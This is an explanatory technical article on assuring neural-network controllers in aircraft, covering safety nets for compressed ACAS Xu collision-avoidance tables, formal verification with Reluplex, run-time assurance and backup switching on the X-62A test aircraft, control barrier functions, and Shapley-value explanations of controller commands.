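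In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table (1.45 per 10,000 encounters against 1.47), but they reversed the direction of a turn more often. The researchers suggest the networks can do better than the table because their scores change smoothly between the table's states.

An average error rate is a poor measure of accuracy in the states that matter most. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with 92–99% of the "clear of conflict" advisories but only 57–70% of the turns. The networks may have been trained on an older version of the tables, which could explain some of this gap. The tables in this comparison have nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory, far more than the 2018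 table. But turns were also harder to reproduce in 2018, when the single large network matched 90–94% of them.

### Finding the errors before flight

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that networks alone cannot compress the table without loss. A safety net adds the missing corrections. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built a safety net for each of two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. HCAS has 40 networks with 53,792 states each, and VCAS has nine with about 4 million states each.

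The engineers train each network on every state in its table. They don't hold back the usual test data, because the network will never receive a state outside the table and the aim is for it to memorise the table. They then run the finished network on every state and compare its advisory with the table's. Wherever the two differ, they store the state and the table's advisory as an entry in the safety net.

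In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest one in the table. For example, it rounds an intruder 9,800 feet away at a bearing of 13 degrees and a relative heading of 170 degrees to 9,000 feet, 9 degrees and 171 degrees. It then searches the safety net for the rounded state. If it finds the state, it issues the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network. If the network would wrongly choose a weak left turn in the example state and the table has a strong one, the safety net contains that state and the aircraft gets the strong turn. The system does not have to detect the error in flight, so it needs no alarm threshold and has no detection delay.

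| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| States checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| States the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Average time per advisory | 20 µs | 46 µs |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

A MiB is about a megabyte. The times per advisory come from a fast desktop processor, but a flight computer a thousand times slower would still finish well within the one-second cycle. Both systems would also fit in the 512 MB of a current flight management computer. A less accurate network needs more stored corrections, but the combined system still gives the right advisory in every state of the table, so the choice of network affects only memory and time. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best.

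The memory saving is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with a table of at least 4 GiB, but that table is for ACAS Xu, which covers many more situations than HCAS or VCAS. A plain list of advisories, at one byte per state, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, which is less than the safety nets that replace it. A more compact file format would shrink the VCAS system to an estimated 20 MiB, but the HCAS networks are larger than the plain list even without any corrections. HCAS also fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. With the full range of speeds and distances, each network would have to cover about 1.2 billion states, and nobody has shown how large the safety net would be.

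Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables exactly without using a network. They turned each table into a decision diagram, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state that stores identical branches only once. Each 944 MB table shrank to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. Both the diagrams and the final safety nets keep only the best advisory, not the scores. ACAS Xu needs the scores to combine advisories for several intruders and to allow for uncertain measurements, so neither method can yet replace the whole table.

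### The gaps between the states

The guarantee covers only the states in the table. In the example above, rounding the bearing from 13 to 9 degrees moves the intruder nearly 700 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally, so the right advisory for the rounded position may be wrong for the real one. The ACAS Xu table has the same problem because it also uses the nearest state. Rounding also removes the smoothness that Julian and colleagues credited for their networks' better results.

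Formal verification can cover the gaps. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a solver that proves properties of networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Here is a network with two of them:

$$y = \max(0,\,x) - 2\max(0,\,x-1)$$

Suppose *y* must never exceed 1 for any *x* from 0 to 3. The first unit outputs *x* in this range. The second is off when *x* is below 1, which gives *y* = *x*, and on when *x* is above 1, which gives *y* = 2 − *x*. Neither expression can exceed 1 in its part of the range, so two short checks prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

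Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and checking every combination of on and off would mean 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property and temporarily allows a unit's output to disagree with its input. It repairs these disagreements one by one and splits a unit into its two cases only if it keeps needing repair. If the search rules out every case, the property holds throughout the region. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these five:

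| Property | Region | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" when a fast intruder is close and head-on | 1,500–1,800 feet, within 3.4° of straight ahead | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| "Strong right" when a slow intruder is very close on the left | 250–400 feet | Proved for the one network tested |
| Score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit when the intruder is distant and slow | Beyond 55,900 feet | Proved for 41 networks; time ran out on 4 |
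| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | One network's whole input range | Time ran out |
| After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when vertical separation is large | Intruder behind, both aircraft fast | Counterexample found |

The first proof took about eight hours in total for the 42 networks. It covers about one forty-millionth of each network's input range by volume. The solver did not finish checking the fourth property, which would have covered a whole network. The solver used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues do not claim that its proofs are strictly sound.

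Although faster methods have followed, Christensen and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that solvers can guarantee selected properties but have not established full agreement with a complete table. They cite a 2023 comparison, which predates the newest solvers, in which no tool could both settle every case and handle large problems. A safety net from 2021 combined the two approaches by using solvers to check the boxes between neighbouring states. It covered 304,000 boxes, but only for aircraft at fixed speeds that had already lost vertical separation.

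### A correct advisory can still end in a collision

These properties each concern a single advisory, but avoiding a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft responds. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, immediate turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They started from every possible near mid-air collision and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states from which the network's advisories would lead to the collision. If these states can be traced back to the distance at which the system first switches on, the network fails in a complete encounter. They found such encounters with the original networks.

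A safety net would help in these encounters only if the table gives better advisories for them. The table itself had about 1.5 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters in Julian and colleagues' simulations, which included sensor noise. A system that matched the table in every state would also reproduce its mistakes.

### Functions without a table

A safety net requires a trusted answer for every input and few enough inputs to check them all. Camera images meet neither requirement. Even the smallest version of the taxiing network, with 8 by 16 greyscale pixels, can receive about 10³⁰⁸ different images. Almost none of these would show a runway, but nobody can list the ones that do, and no table gives the aircraft's true position for each. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, the kind commonly used for images. But a solver can only check a region of inputs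 defined by numerical limits, and nobody knows how to write "a wet runway at dusk" as limits on pixel values. It is easier to prove that small changes to one particular image barely change the output, but such a proof is of little use for other images.

Inner-loop controllers have fewer inputs than camera-based networks, but still too many for every state to be checked. With 12 inputs and 20 values for each, there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ states, and checking them at 20 microseconds each would take about 2,600 years on one processor. A controller trained by reinforcement learning also has no table to compare against. Safety nets therefore suit functions for which engineers already have the answers and use the network only to store them. For these functions, safety nets compete with exact methods such as decision diagrams.

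### Why new weights need a new check

In the two-unit example, changing the −2 to −0.5 makes *y* equal to 2 at *x* = 3, which breaks the property. Changing it to −1.5 leaves the property true, but the property has to be proved again because the old proof used the old weight. Katz and colleagues faced this problem with a network for which they had found a counterexample to one property. They expected retraining to fix the network, but their existing proofs of its other properties would not apply to the retrained version.

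Stored corrections depend on the weights in the same way. Suppose a network is wrong in states A, B and C, and the safety net covers all three. After retraining, the network is wrong only in B and D. It makes fewer errors, but the old safety net doesn't cover D, so the aircraft gets a wrong advisory there. Small changes to the weights can change advisories in distant states. When Julian and colleagues removed connections from their large network, advisories changed sporadically across the whole range of states.

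At the measured speeds, one desktop processor could rerun the check on every HCAS state in under a minute and every VCAS state in about half an hour, far less time than retraining takes. If full-scale ACAS Xu used 40 networks with 1.2 billion states each, the check would take about 11 days, or less if engineers divided it among several processors. After the check, engineers would have to install the new corrections together with the new weights and seek approval for the change.

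Some proofs can carry over from one network to another. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a way to bound how far the outputs of two networks can differ. If no score differs by more than *ε*, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2*ε*, so a property proved for one network with a margin larger than 2*ε* also holds for the other. The researchers proved the head-on property for much smaller networks and used the bound to extend it to the originals in 18 of 27 cases. The other nine needed a new proof on the full network. The same method could preserve some proofs after light retraining.

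If the network kept learning in flight, every update would invalidate the stored corrections. The aircraft would have to repeat the whole check on board, which requires the full table, and if it could carry the full table, it would not need the network.

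## Switching to a backup controller on the X-62A test aircraft

The US Air Force Test Pilot School lets learned controllers fly its X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, without proof that they are safe. An older protective system takes control from them when the aircraft nears a limit. The collision-avoidance safety net requires engineers to list every situation in advance and store the right answer for each, which nobody can do for an aircraft manoeuvring against another pilot.

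### Learned agents in a modified F-16

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 with dogfighting, or combat within visual range, as the test problem. In August 2020, one of the competing AI agents beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the move to a real aircraft in December 2022. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) each flew their own agents on the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A safety pilot on board the two-seat aircraft could take over if anything went wrong. The agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and the results differed somewhat from those in simulation.

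In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the developers, describes training its agents by reinforcement learning in millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of increasingly capable opponents. Engineers then tested the agents in a more detailed simulation and on real aircraft hardware before any flight. They expected an agent to win more than 90% of the matches it started on the offensive and lose fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. The rules for breaking off a fight included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet from other aircraft. Johns Hopkins APL supplied the software framework that connects every team's agents to the aircraft, along with simulated weapons, training rules and safety protocols.

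The first campaign had 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. ACE shared the flights with an Air Force Research Laboratory programme whose agents fought at longer range. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports more than 17 hours under AI control by February 2023.

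In September 2023, an agent fought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the teams began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart. The teams made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

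The safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights, and FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports DARPA's statement that the AI broke no training rules. Both statements come from the organisations that ran the tests. The automatic protections are separate from the safety pilots' switch, and Kohler does not say how often they activated.

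### Controller, monitor, switch and backup

The automatic protections, called "safety trips", date from the late 1990s, and the school left them unchanged when it installed the computers for the AI. According to The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits that together define a safe operating envelope. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says every AI flight therefore counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

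Switching to a backup controller is a form of run-time assurance, and the standard design for this is the Simplex architecture. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) attributes to Simplex the principle of pairing an advanced controller with a simpler one that can take over when behaviour becomes unsafe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that combines a learned controller with a monitor, a verified safe controller and a mechanism for switching between the two controllers.

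In each control cycle, the learned controller computes a command, and the monitor checks whether the backup could still recover the aircraft if it took over one cycle after that command was sent. If so, the switch lets the command through. If not, the backup takes over immediately. The monitor does not need to assess whether the command is a good dogfighting move or how the network arrived at it.

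ASTM F3269, an industry standard for run-time assurance, sets out a similar arrangement for civil aircraft. The first edition, in 2017, covered uncrewed aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. Under the standard, the designer must separate the complex function from the parts that guard against its errors: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The designer must develop these parts to a level of assurance that matches the hazard, and must show that the monitor acts early enough for the recovery to work. The complex function can then have less assurance, provided that it cannot interfere with these parts.

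The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a system of this kind, although it supervises human pilots. It has been in service with the US Air Force since 2014, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance*. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that such systems compare the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. When they predict a crash, they roll the wings level and pull up.

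### How high the switch must come

A dive shows how a designer can set the switching point. Suppose that an aircraft sinks at *v* metres per second and that the backup's only manoeuvre is a pull-up with the wings level. For the first *τ* seconds nothing changes, while the monitor detects the problem, the switch acts and the control surfaces move. The aircraft then accelerates upwards at a net *a* metres per second squared. Before it stops sinking, it loses a height of

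$$H = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

An aircraft sinking at 100 m/s loses 50 metres during a 0.5-second delay, then another 125 metres while it pulls up with a net upward acceleration of 40 m/s², for a total of 175 metres. The pull-up is about 5 g, because one g supports the aircraft's weight and the other four provide the net acceleration. The switch must therefore happen while the aircraft is still above 175 metres plus a margin.

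The monitor has to recalculate the threshold as the aircraft dives, because the required height depends strongly on the sink rate. The aircraft loses 56 metres at a sink rate of 50 m/s and 600 metres at 200 m/s.

The calculation also assumes accurate sensors and a backup controller that pulls up as hard as expected. The next table shows what happens if the altimeter reads 20 metres too high, if the true sink rate is 110 m/s when the sensor reads 100 m/s, and if the pull-up produces only 30 m/s².

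| Case | Lost during delay (m) | Lost during pull-up (m) | Altimeter error (m) | Switching height needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as expected | 50 | 125 | 0 | 175 |
| Altimeter reads too high | 50 | 125 | 20 | 195 |
| Sink rate higher than measured | 55 | 151 | 0 | 206 |
| Weaker pull-up | 50 | 167 | 0 | 217 |
| All three | 55 | 202 | 20 | 277 |

A margin of 50 metres covers any one of these errors but not all three together. With all three errors and a threshold of 225 metres, the aircraft would actually be at 205 metres when the backup took over, and it would hit the ground still sinking at 56 m/s. The errors also make each other worse, since a higher sink rate uses up more height when the pull-up is weak.

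If the aircraft is also banked, the backup must roll it upright before the pull-up has its full effect, and the aircraft loses another 100 metres for each extra second this takes. A larger margin allows for all of this, but it also keeps the learned controller out of airspace it could have used safely. ACE could use a very large margin. Its 10,000-foot floor, about 3,000 metres, is 17 times the height lost in the example.

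### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A switch takes all control away at once. A filter can instead change the command only as much as safety requires. The usual tool is a control barrier function, a function *h* of the aircraft's state *x* that is positive while the aircraft can still stay within its limits and falls to zero at the boundary. The filter allows only those commands *u* that satisfy

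$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\,h(x)$$

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* would change under the command, and *γ* is a positive constant. *h* can fall quickly when the aircraft is far from the boundary, but only more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the boundary. If the learned controller's command satisfies the inequality, the filter does not change it. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest command that does.

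In the dive, ignoring the delay, a suitable *h* is the height that would remain after a full-strength pull-up:

$$h = z - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *z* is the current height. The aircraft loses height at *v*, but an upward acceleration *u* also reduces the sink rate, so *ḣ* = −*v* + *vu*/*a*. Putting this into the inequality gives the smallest upward acceleration that the filter accepts:

$$u \ge a\left(1 - \frac{\gamma h}{v}\right)$$

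With a sink rate of 100 m/s, a maximum of 40 m/s² and *γ* = 0.5 per second, the filter tightens as follows.

| Height (m) | *h* (m) | Smallest acceleration accepted (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 325 | 200 | 0 |
| 225 | 100 | 20 |
| 125 | 0 | 40 |

At 325 metres, the filter only prevents the dive from getting steeper. At 225 metres, it passes a command of 30 m/s² unchanged but raises a command of 5 m/s² to 20 m/s². A switch with no delay would do nothing until 125 metres and then command the full 40 m/s². The filter intervenes earlier but more gently, and a larger *γ* makes it behave more like a switch.

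*h* is easy to write down for a dive but not for an aircraft that also rolls, turns and has several limits to respect. Singletary and colleagues therefore built a system called Guardrails that calculates *h* in flight. It repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. *h* is the smallest margin from any limit during that simulated turn, provided that the aircraft can complete it. The standard filter would also need to know how *h* responds to each small change in the state, and that takes too much computation for a detailed aircraft model. Guardrails avoids this by blending the pilot's command with the backup's:

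$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

The constant *β* sets how early the backup gains influence. If *β* is 0.01 per metre and *h* is 100 metres, *λ* is 0.37, so when the pilot commands 1 g and the backup 4 g, the aircraft gets 2.1 g. The drawback of this shortcut is that it also changes commands that are already safe. A pilot who commands 3 g gets 3.4 g, even if 3 g would have been enough.

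The researchers tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024, in 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. In one test, Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb above the ceiling and then descend below the floor. In others, it turned the aircraft away from a virtual boundary, at bank angles of up to 75 degrees.

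Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, but the measured g-load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The commanded load stayed within the limit, but the aircraft overshot because its real response was more complicated than the simple delay in the model. The model also left out wind and treated the aircraft as a single point. When the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control alternated between the pilot and the backup. A stronger response from the backup would have reduced this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. Guardrails also began to intervene further from the floor than necessary.

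The comparable evidence for a learned controller comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning to hold level flight, on a detailed model of the X-62A. The network flew the simulated X-62A towards another aircraft, and a barrier-function filter made the X-62A swerve. A network that flies straight and level challenges a filter far less than a test pilot who is trying to defeat it.

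### Can a proven backup make up for an unproven controller?

Supporters of run-time assurance hope that engineers can use a learned controller without proving anything about it. The argument needs four premises:

1. The monitor has the aircraft's true state.
2. The backup can recover from every state in which the switch might act.
3. The change of control does no harm itself.
4. Every hazard can be written as a limit on something the monitor measures.

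If all four hold, no command from the learned controller can cause an accident.

Sensor errors undermine the premise about the true state. Zheng and colleagues point out that noise, incomplete observations and unfamiliar conditions all affect the description of the world that a monitor uses. If the altimeter sticks, the monitor will let a dive continue, however well the backup works. Designers usually respond by choosing limits that simple, independent sensors can measure and adding an allowance for sensor error, as in the dive example. This works much better for height and g-load than for the position of a runway in a camera image. But the allowance covers only errors up to the size the designer expected, and a stuck altimeter can be wrong by any amount.

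The backup has to fly the aircraft in whatever condition the learned controller leaves it. Some of the Guardrails tests involved rapid losses of speed, which the system did not control. An aircraft at 80% of its original speed has only 64% of its original lift available. If the wing could originally produce at most 5 g, the pull-up falls to 3.2 g, and the recovery from the 100 m/s dive takes about 280 metres. The backup also has to cope with any damage, such as the fluttering rudder on the small aeroplane.

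A designer can respond by adding speed to the monitored limits and calculating the switching point for the weakest possible pull-up. This works for conditions the designer foresaw, but the system then switches to the backup earlier and more often. Some states have no recovery, so the monitor must keep the aircraft from reaching them. The proof then covers the backup and the boundary together, and both depend on the accuracy of the aircraft model.

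The handover can also go wrong. Gray says that during a safety trip "things still look like they’re going bad initially" before they slowly improve. A pilot who reacts to that first impression could disturb the recovery. If switching is automatic in both directions, the aircraft can alternate between two controllers at the boundary, much as it bobbed up and down near the Guardrails floor. The X-62A avoids this with a one-way trip that ends with the safety pilot in control. A false alarm on a test flight means losing one test point, but in regular service the crew would lose the function mid-flight, and the designer would have to show that they can cope without it.

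The premise about hazards is the hardest to defend, because many kinds of bad flying break no limit. Shield AI's early agents closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. The pilots noticed and suggested a rule of thumb linking closing speed to distance, which the engineers added to the training. A monitor could check such a rule, but the rule could be written only after a pilot had seen the hazard in flight. Other errors are harder to put into numbers. An agent that chooses the wrong target, or an airliner that makes a smooth approach to the wrong airport, may stay within every limit on height, speed and load.

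Defenders of run-time assurance can reasonably restrict it to hazards with measurable limits, but the learned controller then needs separate evidence of safety for all other hazards.

The learned controller also needs to be reasonably reliable, because no backup works every time. If the backup failed once in 10,000 takeovers and the learned controller triggered it once in 100 flight hours, there would be one accident per million flight hours. Guidance for airliners sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at about one per billion flight hours. To meet that rate with this backup, the learned controller could trigger it only once in 100,000 flight hours.

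### What the frequent updates show

The X-62A is good evidence that engineers can replace a learned controller quickly when its safety case depends on other parts of the system. In December 2022, they switched between agents in minutes. In the Edwards Air Force Base account, an official from the Air Force Research Laboratory's programme said the team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours. The official credited much of this to the safety trips. The 200 limits did not depend on the agent's weights, so they remained valid when the agent changed. By contrast, the stored corrections for a collision-avoidance network are useless once its weights change.

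Later tests followed the same pattern. In Have Remy, a project that Aerospace America dates to 2025, Test Pilot School students worked with Lockheed Martin on an agent that evades missiles. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin tests missile evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that the project included more than 100 test points, and that engineers tested software updates in hours and sent them to the aircraft in the field. The students also gave feedback on algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. This comparison could reveal a bad update even if it breaks no limits.

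In April 2026, the school ran two more campaigns. In one, an agent used live infrared sensor data to intercept a real aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The other campaign added an agent from an outside supplier and tested improved safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

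The approach is no longer limited to the X-62A. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot can use a switch to change between human and AI control.

In Sweden, Saab let Centaur, the German company Helsing's AI agent, fly its Gripen E fighter. Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025) reports three flights, the first on 28 May 2025. Helsing (2025) says that the technology uses self-play reinforcement learning, in which agents train against each other. Centaur manoeuvred against another Gripen beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* notes that a safety pilot could take over.

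Saab presents the flights as proof that it can update the Gripen's software quickly without neglecting safety, and Janes describes a wider aim of turning software around in days and weeks. In November 2026, Saab announced that it had also flown its own agent. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports that the company needed no special experimental aircraft for this. These are a manufacturer's claims about speed and convenience, with little information about how the aircraft would recover from a bad command.

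On the X-62A, engineers made the reported updates between flights. The flights are therefore evidence that one frozen model can be replaced quickly with another, but they did not test learning in service. The safety trips would still apply to a model that changed its own weights in flight, because they do not depend on the weights, though the checks in simulation and on aircraft hardware would no longer cover the version in use.

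The safety trips also protect the aircraft but do not check how well an agent fights, so an update that made an agent lose every dogfight would not trigger them. APL coordinated changes to the control laws and the aircraft's onboard software as well as to the agents, so each flight needed careful preparation by people who knew the whole system.

### From a test range to an airline

A crewed test aircraft flies under conditions that an airline cannot reproduce. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned flight test, lists some of them. A human pilot flies the aircraft into and out of the test range, the team plans every scenario and tries it in simulation first, and a ground station monitors each phase. The safety pilot is a specialist who expects the controller to fail, whereas an airline pilot might supervise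 the same function for thousands of uneventful hours and then have to take over without warning.

An airliner's structure is also designed for lower loads, and must normally withstand 2.5 g, compared with the 5 g in the dive example. At 2.5 g, the same recovery would lose about 390 metres of altitude instead of 175. Airliners rarely sink at 100 m/s, but their backup controllers would have to use gentler manoeuvres and start them sooner.

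Landing is a harder case, because a minimum height cannot apply to an aircraft that has to touch the ground. An airliner sinking at 3.5 m/s on final approach, with a one-second delay and a net upward acceleration of 2 m/s², would lose nearly 7 metres before it started to climb. Below that height, the backup can no longer avoid the runway, so it must be able either to land or to touch down and climb away safely. The monitor needs limits on sink rate, speed and position over the runway that change as the aircraft descends. Fights above 10,000 feet do not test the backup or the monitor in these conditions.

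The flights are also far too few to show that the accident rate is low. If 21 identical flights pass without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The software changed between the 21 ACE flights, so they tested the unchanged safety trips and the team's skill more than any single agent. An airline would fly one approved version on many aircraft at once, and any change to that version would need its own approval.

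## Explaining a learned controller's commands during flight

The safety trips on the X-62A work the same way regardless of why an agent issued a command. However, a pilot might want to know the reasons before overruling a controller, a monitor could check them for sudden changes, and an engineer or accident investigator may need them to find a fault. The first two uses require real-time explanations, which arrive soon enough to act on. Most published work uses feature attribution, which divides a command among the controller's inputs, for example by attributing 7 degrees of elevator to the pitch angle and 2 to the airspeed.

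### Dividing a command between two inputs

Many attribution methods build on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings according to what each player contributed. Take a toy controller that uses the elevator to bring the nose back to its target:

$$u = \frac{120\,e}{v}$$

Here *e* is how many degrees the nose is above its target, *v* is the airspeed in metres per second, and *u* is the elevator angle in degrees, where positive pushes the nose down. The controller uses more elevator at low speed because slower air pushes on it with less force. In normal flight *e* is 1 and *v* is 60, so the command is 2 degrees. If the nose rises to 4 degrees above its target and the speed drops to 40, the command becomes 12 degrees. To divide the extra 10 degrees between *e* and *v*, an engineer runs the controller with every combination of their normal and current values.

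| Inputs at their current values | Command (°) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| Pitch error only | 8 |
| Airspeed only | 3 |
| Both | 12 |

If the pitch error changes first, it adds 6 degrees to the command and the airspeed then adds 4. If the airspeed changes first, it adds 1 degree and the pitch error then adds 9. Each input's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, which is 7.5 degrees for the pitch error and 2.5 for the airspeed.

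For a controller with *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, and *f*(*S*) is the expected command when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, note that no other division meets the same four fairness conditions.

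The answer still depends on which state is treated as normal. If the nose is normally exactly on target, the same 12-degree command splits into 10 degrees for the pitch error and 2 for the airspeed, even though the controller has not changed. SHAP, the most common family of methods, usually compares the current state with a sample of recorded ones, so the choice of recordings affects the explanation. Mixing values from different moments can also produce a flight condition that no aircraft could be in, where the network's output means little.

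### Attributions near the stall

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning* (De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen, 2023) explains a controller in a simulated Cessna Citation. One network, with ten hidden neurons, moved the elevator 50 times a second to follow a pitch rate that swung up and down by 5 degrees per second. The aircraft flew at 56 to 58 metres per second, just above its stall speed of about 55. A second network controlled the ailerons and rudder during rolling manoeuvres at a sideslip angle of 13 degrees.

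In the faster pitching manoeuvre, the target and actual pitch rates each contributed tens of degrees to the elevator command, while the angle of attack contributed only about one degree. When the nose was already rising quickly, the controller pushed it down, as it should. The rudder command was more worrying because the yaw rate changed it by only thousandths of a degree, and in the direction that makes yawing worse. The reward for this network had no term for yaw rate, and the yaw rate rose slowly during the simulation. An engineer who sees this can add a yaw-rate term to the reward and retrain the network.

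Each attribution formed an almost straight line when plotted against its input. This suggested a simple control law that multiplies each input by a constant and adds the results. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen tested this by building such a law from the lines, feeding it the recorded flight data and comparing its commands with the controller's. The commands matched closely in the rolling manoeuvre. In the faster pitching manoeuvre, the rebuilt law's commands followed the right pattern but were mostly the wrong size, and in the slower one they missed an entire oscillation of the elevator.

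The reason is that this controller keeps learning as it flies, while SHAP assumes fixed weights. The researchers chose stretches of flight in which the weights barely moved, but the weights still varied by 7 to 8% in the pitching manoeuvres, compared with 1.9% in the rolling one. When they split a single 20-second cycle into six pieces and explained each separately, the match improved and the lines had a different slope in each piece, so an explanation of this controller went out of date within seconds.

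A frozen model avoids that problem. In *Explainable deep reinforcement learning for three-axis robust attitude control*, Yue, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained separate networks for the pitch, roll and yaw of a flying wing. This type of aircraft has no tail, and movement about one axis disturbs the others. They tracked the attributions over time and used flight dynamics to interpret how the networks counteract these disturbances and actuator delay. Interpreting attributions this way can make an explanation plausible, but it may still misdescribe the network, which is why the rebuilt control law was a useful test.

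Engineers can also use attributions to compare versions of a controller. *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation* (2025) describes four drone agents trained independently to fly through tunnels. All four relied most on the edges of nearby obstacles, so the pattern probably comes from the task and not from one network's training. Comparing attributions before an in-service update could show that the new version relies on different cues, even if both versions pass the same tests. This comparison needs plenty of flight data. To rank the inputs behind each command, an earlier drone study, *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (2020), used 2,858 time steps from 20 flights.

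### Thousands of calculations per command

The two-input example needed four runs of the controller, and each additional input doubles that number. A controller with 12 inputs needs up to 2¹², or 4,096, runs per explanation. Explaining 50 commands a second would therefore take up to about 205,000 runs a second. Marquis and Farhood's simplest network uses 14,000 operations per run, so it would need nearly three billion operations a second, about three times what a cheap processor can do.

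A smaller network does not solve this. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) measured 19 to 24 microseconds per run for a tiny quadrotor controller on its own processor. The next table multiplies that time by the number of runs each method would need for a controller with 12 inputs. It assumes that a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass, and that a network trained to produce attributions is as small as the controller. One control cycle lasts 20 milliseconds.

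| Method | Passes through a network | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values, 200 reference states | 819,200 | 16–20 s |
| Exact Shapley values, one reference state | 4,096 | 78–98 ms |
| DeepSHAP, 200 reference states | about 400 | 8–10 ms |
| 20 random orders, one reference state | 222 | 4–5 ms |
| Saliency map | 2 | under 0.1 ms |
| Network trained to produce attributions | 1 | about 0.02 ms |

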